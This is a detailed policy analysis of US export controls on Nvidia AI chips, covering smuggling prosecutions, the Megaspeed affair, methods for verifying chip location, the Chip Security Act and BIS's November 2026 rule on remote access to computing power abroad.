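Anthropic was able to switch off Fable 5 worldwide within hours, but BIS cannot do the same to a server in Malaysia or Thailand. It depends on owners to keep their servers where the rules allow, and some have not. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips reaching China illegally. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

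The scale of chip smuggling is uncertain. Defendants in one American case have admitted to a scheme involving at least $160 million worth of chips, while prosecutors in another allege about $2.5 billion. Researchers' estimates reach hundreds of thousands of chips.

### Guilty pleas and charges

On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department announced an investigation it called Operation Gatekeeper. A Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the department, they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using paperwork that misstated the goods and their destination. Prosecutors charged two other men, and the government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash. Also on 8 December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell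 the H200 to approved Chinese customers.

The Super Micro case of March 2026 is much larger, but the charges are still allegations. Prosecutors accused three men affiliated with the American server maker, including an executive and another senior employee, of conspiring to smuggle servers to China. They did not charge the company. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, report that after the real servers had gone to China, the defendants allegedly set up dummies for inspectors to find, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit.

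*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites press reports that OBON, a Bangkok firm, received at least about $2.5 billion worth of the servers. Running them would have taken more than 100 megawatts, and Thailand's data centres have only a few hundred megawatts in total. An exporter could have compared these figures before shipping.

Prosecutors in Singapore accuse the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in Southeast Asia, of running a smuggling operation. He has pleaded not guilty.

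### Chips in public records

Some smuggled chips appear in ordinary business documents. In a September study of Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers, C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Sellers had bundled the chips into much larger contracts, and most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. C4ADS also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025.

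The two findings together cover roughly 500 chips at the universities' average price of about $30,000 each. C4ADS says its results almost certainly understate the trade, because it searched six months of government records and counted only chips named in them. The study is therefore good evidence that several routes exist, but not of how many chips pass through them.

Bloomberg journalists found loan filings in which a Chinese company offered a GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan. They matched the serial number to a rack made by Gigabyte of Taiwan, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. The filings placed the rack in a Shanghai data centre, although it has always been illegal to send Blackwell chips to China without a licence. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once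 said that such racks, which can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, were too big to smuggle. Nobody has established how this one reached Shanghai.

Grunewald writes that, according to other Chinese financing documents, Moonshot AI rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from an online liquor seller's subsidiary. Moonshot disputes the filings.

### How many chips

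*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a widely cited CNAS report from June 2025, estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The report uses reported cases and other indirect evidence, and its range is wide because smugglers leave few records.

Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 covers a longer period, up to the end of 2025, and measures computing power in H100 equivalents, not physical chips. A B300 has the total processing performance of about 3.5 H100s, so 190,000 smuggled B300s would account for the whole estimate. If an H100 costs $30,000 and a B300 $40,000, the smuggled chips would be worth about $20 billion if they were all H100s, or $7.6 billion if they were all B300s. The $160 million in Operation Gatekeeper would then be 1% to 2% of the trade.

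Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips used remotely make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Epoch attributes about a third to smuggling and does not count chips rented abroad, so the two estimates are broadly compatible. They are not independent, however, because researchers in this small field use many of the same press reports.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, became one of Nvidia's biggest customers in Southeast Asia within about two years. It puts Nvidia servers in data centres in the region and rents them out, mostly to Chinese companies such as Alibaba. Alice Huang, who is not related to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took a controlling stake in 2023, according to Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*. Megaspeed's assets grew about 90-fold between late 2023 and 2024, to almost $3 billion, according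 to Singapore company records cited by AP. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more.

Megaspeed faces two separate accusations, one of which concerns who really runs it. Renting to Chinese companies was generally legal. But if investigators concluded that the headquarters of Megaspeed or its ultimate parent were in China, every sale of Nvidia's best chips to the company since November 2023 would have needed a licence, even if no chip ever left Southeast Asia. New York Times reporters who visited the Singapore office in 2025 found two employees and learned that most of the directors lived in China. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. C4ADS describes a network of owners who "may have ties" to China.

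The other accusation is that Megaspeed sent chips into China. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips. Nvidia said it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them told Bloomberg they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, and Jensen Huang said it had "counted every one". Nvidia has not published how many it found in those warehouses.

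Huang gave the Senate a less reassuring account of earlier checks, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He said Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect its shipments, and "we got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list, which other accounts date to June 2025. Both accounts of the checks can be true, since the blocked inspections came before the audit. Huang also said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed and was still investigating.

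Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after Nvidia put it on a no-sale list, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia sells much of its hardware through other companies, so server makers or distributors may have supplied the chips.

The largest and least certain smuggling claim in the affair comes from two people who know Alice Huang. They told The Information that she had helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia shipments through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. The implied price of about $31,000 a chip is plausible but does not confirm the account. It is also unclear how many of these chips, if any, came from Megaspeed. Reuters later examined 110 internal Megaspeed contracts from 2024 and 2025, covering $13.3 billion of Nvidia equipment. Sostav's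 *Megaspeed, оказавшаяся в центре скандала, заключила контракты на $13,3 млрд* reports that the contracts do not show that any of this equipment entered China.

Megaspeed denies smuggling. It says it obeys US export law and has hired an American law firm to count its chips. Alice Huang left the company in August 2025. Jensen Huang lost his job for 11 days in November 2026 because their affair was disclosed. The suspicion that she worked for Chinese intelligence is unproven, and Beijing denies it. The attorney general has said investigators have reached no conclusions about her, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid China Chip Scandal*.

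### The dispute between the Treasury and Commerce

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In a joint statement with the Justice Department in November 2026, it said it had since requested Nvidia's sales records, interviewed people and carried out a site check, according to CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal*. The article does not give the date of the site check or describe what officials saw.

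The Justice Department now leads the investigation. It took over after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Commerce officials handling the case in August 2025. A person familiar with the investigation denied that Nvidia had intervened, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*. Referring a possible crime to prosecutors is normal procedure, so the timing does not show that the lawyer's message caused the transfer.

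BIS could have put Megaspeed on the Entity List without waiting for a criminal case. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television on 13 November that his department, the State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had supported listing the company for months, but that Commerce "has the pen". According to Freedom Bunker's *I Don't Know* (2026), a repost of news reports, Axios reported that President Trump had approved action against suspected diverters in May, August and November, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had held it up each time. Lutnick reportedly warned of a trade war with China. The Commerce Department denied that he and Bessent had argued about Megaspeed, and said that the whole administration decides whom to list.

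According to the same repost, BIS had not added any company to the Entity List for more than a year. If so, the freeze would fit Lutnick's reported worry about trade, and Megaspeed may not have received special protection. The White House said that Trump still had full confidence in Lutnick. The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

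BIS listed Megaspeed and six affiliates on 23 November, hours after Nvidia reinstated Huang. In *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, Shilov (2026) doubts that the listing still makes much sense. Nvidia had stopped selling to the company 17 months earlier, and a listing does not recover chips a company already has.

### What BIS can afford and whom it can punish

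In fiscal 2025 BIS had a budget of about $191 million for all its controls, including those on chips. At the start of that year it had one export control officer for the whole of Southeast Asia. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for fiscal 2027, a tenth of the reported value of Megaspeed's imports. Avellar and Grunewald expect that BIS would be short of resources even with that budget, and they criticise its outdated technology.

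The law allows severe penalties. For each violation, a court can impose up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Without going to court, BIS can impose a civil fine of about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Large companies with American business take these penalties seriously. Seagate agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million over hard drives it had sold to Huawei, and the software company Cadence agreed in 2025 to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university.

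Fines do much less to deter smugglers. Suppose a smuggler pays $300,000 for a server with eight H200s and sells it in China at the October 2026 asking price of about $900,000. The profit before other costs is $600,000, the same as the largest civil fine BIS could impose for the purchase. The fine would only cancel the profit even if BIS caught every sale, which it does not. Prison is a stronger threat, but only for people American prosecutors can arrest or extradite.

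Nvidia and the server makers are mostly not liable for what resellers do. Chips often pass from Nvidia to a server maker, then to a distributor and one of many small resellers before reaching a customer. Under BIS guidance, sellers may not deliberately avoid learning about warning signs. But because liability depends on knowledge, the earlier sellers have little reason to track a chip after an apparently honest sale.

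### The affiliates rule and its uncertain status

The Entity List identifies organisations by name, so a listed company can buy through a subsidiary that is not on it. BIS's affiliates rule of September 2025 automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by one or more listed organisations. The rule adds together the shares of different listed organisations, so a company is restricted if two listed companies each own 25% of it. It also applies down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns half of company B, and B owns half of company C, then C is restricted, although the listed company's indirect share of C is only 25%.

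BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025, after the United States and China agreed a trade truce. It is unclear whether BIS has extended the suspension. Two weeks after the year ended, BIS listed six of Megaspeed's affiliates by name. If the rule was still suspended, BIS would have had to name them to restrict them, but it might have done so anyway to make the listing clearer for exporters. Until this is clear, a careful seller has to treat half-owned subsidiaries as restricted.

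The rule might not have stopped sales to Megaspeed, because it applies only to companies with a listed owner. The public evidence about Megaspeed concerns its owners' possible Chinese ties, not whether any of them is listed.

### Checking location, users and uses

Avellar and Grunewald separate three questions an inspector might ask: whether the chips are where they should be, who has them, and what that customer uses them for. They rate methods that BIS, exporters or outside auditors could introduce within about a year.

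| Question | Method | Rated effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Tracing shipping documents | Low | Sellers can forge them |
| Location | Visiting the data centre | High | Expensive and intrusive, and operators can stage a visit |
| Location | Video inspection | Medium | Operators can stage or fake the picture |
| Location | Asking for randomly chosen chips back at short notice | High | Nobody has tried it for export controls |
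| Location | Timing a chip's replies to a server | High | Little use while chips are in transit or storage |
| User | Searching company records before a sale | Medium | Does not monitor the buyer afterwards |
| Use | Comparing the stated use with the buyer's business | Low | A plausible business can still lie |
| Use | Auditing how much capacity a cloud company sells to each customer | Medium | Needs access to the company's records |

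Timing a chip's reply can show how far away it could be, because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back. In optical fibre, a signal covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 5 milliseconds must have come from a chip within about 500 kilometres. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, and a round trip through fibre would take at least 38 milliseconds, so a chip in Shanghai could not reply fast enough to appear to be near a server in Singapore, even if its owner forged the paperwork.

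A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because a busy network could delay the reply from a chip that is where it should be. The method is also harder to use near borders. Hanoi is only about 130 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there would need an answer within about 1.3 milliseconds to rule out a chip on the other side. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could also answer for that chip while it was somewhere else.

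Timing checks also work only on chips that are running. Huang told the Senate that data centres often leave new servers in boxes for weeks or months, and during that time someone has to open the boxes to check them. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest running timing checks constantly and sending an inspector when one fails. Judging by the Super Micro charges, the inspector should confirm the identity of the hosts, test that the machines work and look for labels that have been tampered with.

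Checking company records before a sale might have raised questions about a liquor seller's subsidiary that dealt in AI servers. Such checks work poorly for a company that really does rent out computing power, because any number of chips can look reasonable. For Megaspeed, the useful information was about its owners and its almost empty office.

How a customer uses the chips is the hardest thing to check. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, network traffic and power for billing, and Ansari rates the use of these records for checks as feasible today. Ansari also cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from such data. Even at that accuracy, many alarms would be false if training runs were rare. If 50 of 1,000 jobs were training runs and the software was wrong about 5% of jobs of either kind, it would flag about 47 training runs and 47 other jobs. Nobody has systematically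 tested the software against customers who disguise their work, and its accuracy falls when they split the work among several providers. It also cannot distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one.

A chip that counted its own operations would give better evidence. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for this, but they are meant for finding faults, and the chip's owner can access them through its control software. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop, then about four more years to spread widely.

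### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make some form of checking compulsory. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose from several kinds, including location signals, on-site audits and statements by the companies themselves. Exporters would have to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a forbidden country, including because of tampering.

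*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) compares the committee's text with the original bill and finds it slower and weaker. Rehman has no legal training. The original gave the department 180 days for the basic requirement. The committee's version also gives it two years to assess stronger mechanisms and two more to decide whether to require them. If the president signed the bill in December 2026, the basic checks might not start until December 2027 and the stronger ones until December 2030. Rehman also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, not surprise ones, so an operator could move equipment before the visit. The department could act faster and make its audits unannounced. It could also choose the weakest option, company statements, which would add little to the assurances smugglers already give.

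The act had not become law by early December 2026. Eastland reported that, like the AI OVERWATCH Act, it was due to become part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for the last half century. In November the administration was discussing the Chip Security Act with lawmakers but had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

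### Nvidia's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, says Nvidia's staff told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to requests for comment on Foster's account.

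On 30 November Nvidia largely answered the question itself by announcing that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which estimates a chip's location partly from the delay in its communications (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). The association could still reply, correctly, that software on the servers of cooperative customers does not prove that checks would work against a determined smuggler. But the committee's version of the act would require reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", not a perfect mechanism.

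Nvidia's main public argument has been about security. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that any backdoor or remote off-switch in a chip would be a gift to hackers and hostile states. Chinese regulators had just questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors in the H20, so the company also had sales to protect. The argument is strong against an off-switch, since anyone who stole the controls could shut down chips used by hospitals and banks as well as smuggled ones, but it is much weaker against a signed reply to a timing request, which gives the sender no power over the chip. The committee's text does not require an off-switch for the basic mechanism, although the later assessment of stronger mechanisms could raise the issue again.

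Huang has also said that Nvidia cannot follow its products through such a complicated supply chain. He told senators that the smuggling happens "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". This fairly describes how resellers work and is a good reason to doubt shipping documents. But a location check relies on data from the chip rather than the reseller, so the number of companies in between doesn't affect it.

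Nvidia's new programme also includes physical inspections after delivery and a chief compliance officer who will report to Huang. The appointment settles who is responsible for export compliance, a question raised in Congress. Lawmakers said Huang had described his general counsel as responsible, but the general counsel had told them he was not. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers who refuse to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

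Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips so far, which may be fewer than Megaspeed alone imported. Nvidia earns its revenue from the customers it would be checking. Its reported count of Megaspeed's chips rose from 86,000 to substantially all of them without a published explanation. Under the act, the Commerce Department would decide which checks are good enough, and failures would have to be reported to BIS.

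## Renting chips abroad and the remote-access rule of November 2026

Megaspeed's business was renting out chips, so Chinese companies would have been using most of its chips even if Nvidia's inspectors had found every one of them in Southeast Asia. For years BIS had told companies that its rules did not cover selling computing time, because that was a service. In November 2026 BIS began to require a licence for supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies anywhere outside the United States.

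### Why renting was not an export

US export law regulates the movement and use of items. A customer who rents chips sends data and a program to a data centre over the internet and gets the results back, while the hardware stays in place and its owner does not change.

BIS drew the legal conclusion in an advisory opinion of January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS was considering the grid and cloud computing of the time, years before large language models.

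The October 2023 chip rule required a licence for chips sent "for an entity" headquartered in China, and most companies took this to cover only Chinese buyers. A Malaysian company with no Chinese owner could therefore import H100s without a licence and rent all of them to Alibaba. Alibaba could then train a model on them and download the weights to Hangzhou. The weights rule of January 2025 might have covered some of these models, but BIS never enforced it.

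The January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China (Federal Register, 2026) required the Chinese buyer to keep unauthorised parties from using its chips remotely. But a data centre in Malaysia needed no licence to buy the same chip, so BIS had none to attach such a condition to.

### How much computing power Chinese companies rented

The National Law Review writes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of advanced American AI chips, while Chinese demand for direct imports fell. Import figures alone cannot show how many of the chips served Chinese customers remotely and how many were sent on to China.

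In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented Nvidia servers. Their employer had first signed the lease through a Singapore subsidiary, and later registered a Malaysian company with three local directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. That November the newspaper reported that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips, which the Shanghai start-up INF Tech was meant to use. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent was getting access to much of a data centre in Osaka with about 15,000 Blackwell chips, through the Japanese company Datasection. Japan is one of America's closest partners, and a control limited to Southeast Asia would not have covered this case.

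BIS "did not quantify" the trade when it announced its rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). A rough figure follows from two estimates already mentioned. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had chips equivalent to about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025, of which smugglers had supplied 660,000. Grunewald thinks that smuggled and remotely used chips together make up almost half of the computing power China uses. If *R* is the rented amount, then

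(660,000 + *R*) ÷ (2,000,000 + *R*) = the share that is smuggled or rented

If the share is 45%, *R* is about 440,000 H100s, and if it is 50%, *R* is about 680,000. Rented chips would then provide roughly 18% to 25% of the computing power available to Chinese developers. The result is sensitive to small errors in either estimate, but a total in the hundreds of thousands is believable because Megaspeed alone had imported at least 136,000 chips.

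### The guidance of May 2025 and May 2026

BIS first addressed offshore use in detail on 13 May 2025, the day it said it would stop enforcing the Diffusion Framework. It warned suppliers that they might need a licence if they knew that a foreign cloud company would use their chips to train AI models for Chinese customers, and that the models would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial training. BIS also advised exporters to look more closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, according to the National Law Review. Ten megawatts can power about 5,000 GB300s at 2 kilowatts each.

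In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, after a year of doubt, BIS confirmed that the 2023 licence requirement still covered Chinese subsidiaries abroad, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). A Chinese group could not build its own Malaysian data centre with unlicensed Blackwell chips, but it could still rent the same chips from a Malaysian company.

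BIS did not try to undo past sales. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that data centres could keep using chips they already had and suppliers could keep servicing them. Nobody outside the companies and the government knows how many chips reached Chinese subsidiaries during the year of confusion.

### The new control and its limit

BIS announced the rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 15 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal over Jensen Huang, who had resigned from Nvidia three days before the announcement. The scandal may explain the timing, but the rule is 132 pages long and lawyers describe it as long-awaited, so it had probably been in preparation for much longer.

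BIS stated in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." WilmerHale reads the wording as a sign that the departments disagreed over whether to issue the rule. BIS now has to interpret and enforce the rule, and its parent department, Commerce, had reportedly resisted action against Megaspeed.

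The main provision is a new section of the EAR, 744.24. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips or servers needs a licence if they know the equipment is going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there also count. The data centre can be anywhere outside the United States. Besides China, Russia and Iran, the D:5 countries include Cambodia, Iraq, Lebanon and Nicaragua, but few companies in those last four countries rent hundreds of AI chips.

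BIS will review applications case by case, and no licence exceptions apply unless it says otherwise. The control covers both classes of AI chip, 3A090.a and 3A090.b, but not separate high-bandwidth memory. It also applies to foreign-made products that contain these American chips, although foreign products with only small amounts of American content normally fall outside the EAR. Shipments already on their way on 19 November could continue under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days.

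An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

A data centre can therefore rent out at most 758 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence under this section. The limit is about 45% of the Diffusion Framework's low-volume allowance of 1,699 H100s a year, although that allowance counted all of a buyer's imports.

All the reported rentals would have exceeded the limit. If the 300 servers in Malaysia each held eight H100s, they came to about three times the limit. The chips meant for INF Tech came to almost seven times the limit, and the Osaka data centre to about 45 times.

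A Chinese developer limited to 758 H100s could train a model like DeepSeek's V3, but slowly. V3's final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s, so it would have taken about five months on 758 chips. A run many times larger would be impractical.

The limit also counts the speed of the chips but not how long a customer uses them. A Chinese company that rented 800 H100s for a weekend would push a data centre over the limit, but one that rented 700 for three years would not. Running at 40% of their rated speed, those 700 chips would perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations over the three years, more than Epoch estimates it took to train the original GPT-4.

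### Linked data centres

BIS adds together the computing power of linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a Chinese customer's chips among them. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and a digital connection is enough to link them. The firm advises companies with several sites to consider whether to keep the computing power that serves Chinese customers separate from the rest.

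It is less clear what happens if a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. No operator exceeds the limit alone, and the customer, not the operators, would connect the sites. This arrangement would slow a very large training run, because its chips would have to exchange results constantly over long distances. It would have little effect on answering users' questions, since each site can run its own copy of the model. The rule is therefore likely to restrict Chinese training abroad more than Chinese AI services abroad.

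### Working "to or for" a Chinese company

Chinese customers could also use an intermediary, so the control covers computing power provided "to or for" a restricted company. According to Holland & Knight, BIS applies this to non-Chinese customers that train AI models for a Chinese company, help to train them or supply models to it. Suppose a Singaporean start-up rents 1,000 H100s in Norway to train a model for a Chinese carmaker. The supplier of the chips needs a licence if it knows about the arrangement.

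To show that it did not know of a forbidden use, the supplier must obtain information on how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in China owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. According to the rule's preamble, this should stop companies from escaping the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". BIS has in mind companies like the Malaysian one with local directors and an offshore parent. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be widening the idea of an ultimate parent from a company's owners to whoever controls it.

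If the data centre refuses to answer, or cannot, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use until the supplier resolves the doubt. Previously, a seller who asked few questions had a fairly good defence because liability depended on knowledge, but asking too little is now a risk in itself. The supplier still relies on what the data centre tells it, however, and a dishonest operator can produce a plausible list of customers.

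Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a data centre that goes over the limit after delivery needs a licence even if its owner and operator had nothing to do with the original import, and that suppliers that ship without a licence must warn it of this. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also advises those who finance data centres, since a lender's collateral may lose much of its value if the main tenant is Chinese and BIS refuses the licence.

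### BIS's claim about rentals since 2023

BIS also reinterpreted its 2023 rule, which could matter more to some companies than the new section. It said the phrase "for an entity" had never been limited to Chinese buyers and had always covered chips for a data centre in which a Chinese company was the only remote user or used more than 50% of the computing power. BIS said companies that had shipped such chips without a licence "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure".

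Suppliers therefore have to apply two tests. The table shows the results for data centres with no Chinese owner that contain only H100s.

| H100s in the data centre | Rented to Chinese companies | New limit of 12 million TPP | Older rule, as BIS reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 (100%) | Below | Licence needed if one company is the user |
| 1,000 | 600 (60%) | Below | Licence needed if one company is the user |
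| 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | Above, licence needed | Below 50% |
| 10,000 | 700 (7%) | Below | Below 50% |

The older rule applies to a small data centre with one Chinese tenant, while the new rule applies to a large data centre in which Chinese companies use only a small part of the chips.

Nvidia seems to have prepared for this interpretation. According to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*, it told data-centre operators earlier in November that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies.

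BIS has a textual argument, because "for" can mean "on behalf of", and a provider that buys chips at the request of a single Chinese customer is close to buying them on that customer's behalf. But BIS's past positions weaken this argument. Its 2009 and 2014 opinions treated computing capacity as outside the EAR, and it asked for comments on how to deal with cloud access in the same October 2023 rule that contained the phrase. If the phrase had already covered the largest rentals, BIS could have told companies so then. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions "significant but contestable", and the National Law Review mocks the idea that the ban was there all along.

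Companies still face legal risk. The government has five years to bring a case, so a shipment from late 2023 remains open to prosecution until late 2028. A company that voluntarily discloses past sales might get a lighter penalty, but it would also concede that BIS's reading is right.

### Recommendation systems

The new licence requirement does not apply if a data centre provides the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system". BIS defines this as a tool "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" products, content or services to users. A system that generates new content does not qualify. The supplier has to report an exempt arrangement to BIS.

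The exception covers the ordinary business of online shops and social media companies. Chinese groups with customers abroad, such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which created TikTok, need many chips to recommend videos and products to hundreds of millions of people, and BIS does not consider this a comparable threat.

Both groups also develop large language models, however, and the same chips can do either job. Switching 5,000 of them from ranking videos to training a model would need a licence, but it takes only a change of software and could go unnoticed. The exception has no upper limit on computing power, so a false report could hide a cluster far larger than 758 H100s. Because the exception uses the word "exclusively", an investigator has to find only some other use, without measuring how much of it there was.

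### Ninety days for existing customers

Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Comments on the rule close on 19 January, so operators will have to apply before they know whether BIS will change the terms.

WilmerHale finds two gaps in this provision. BIS does not identify which existing prohibition the licence would lift, and it does not define a "significant" amount of computing power for this purpose, although it presumably means 12 million TPP. The threat is also milder than a fine. An operator that keeps its Chinese customers risks being refused its next chips, which is serious for a company that has to replace them every few years but much less so for one that is about to sell its business.

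### Licences for five countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of these countries, whoever the customer is. When reviewing applications, BIS will consider national security, the quality of the country's own export controls and its cooperation with American enforcement, according to the National Law Review. The Commerce Secretary can add further countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

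Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files a monthly report. The report is due on the first business day of the following month and must name the parties and their ultimate parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the final destination. Microsoft can keep equipping its data centres in Malaysia, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for a licence for each order. The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, and the reports give BIS a regular record of where the chips go.

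The exemption does not extend to the customers. WilmerHale stresses that the data-centre control has no exception for American operators abroad, so an American company needs a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to ByteDance from a data centre in Singapore, but not from one in Texas. Officials may worry less about rentals from data centres in the United States because American courts can order access to the records or stop the service. But the customer still takes the finished model home, and the new rule does not include the Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers.

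BIS now presumes denial if Alibaba wants H200s for its own data centre in Singapore, but reviews the application case by case if a Singaporean company wants the same chips to rent to Alibaba.

Foreign operators have also lost a way to earn approval in advance. According to Holland & Knight and Katten, the repeal of the Diffusion Framework ended the validated end-user programme for data centres. Only the general validated end-user programme remains, so a trustworthy Malaysian company has fewer ways to distinguish itself from a careless one.

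### Does BIS have the authority?

Congress gave BIS power over exports, re-exports and transfers of items, but did not mention renting. BIS therefore treats the sale of computing time as a change in how the hardware is used. Under the EAR, a change of end use within a foreign country is an in-country transfer, so BIS argues that a data centre that starts serving Chinese companies above the limit has "transferred" its chips and needs permission.

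There are precedents for restricting chips according to their use, such as the licence exporters have needed since 2022 to send chips to a Chinese supercomputer. The weak point is that a cloud company's use of its chips may not change when its customer does. If it rents them first to a Korean bank and then to a Chinese one, the chips process customers' requests in both cases. BIS has to maintain that the customer's nationality makes it a different use.

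BIS's earlier support for the Remote Access Security Act also raises doubts about the rule's legality. That bill would extend the Export Control Reform Act to foreign adversaries' remote use of controlled technology, and WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed the change. An opposing lawyer would certainly bring this up. It does not prove that the rule is illegal, because agencies often support bills that would settle a question they believe they could win in court.

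The House passed the bill by a very large majority in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). It had not become law when BIS published its rule, and it was not among the chip bills reported in early December to be going into the annual defence bill. If this Congress does not pass it, the bill will lapse when the next Congress meets in January 2027, and supporters would have to reintroduce it.

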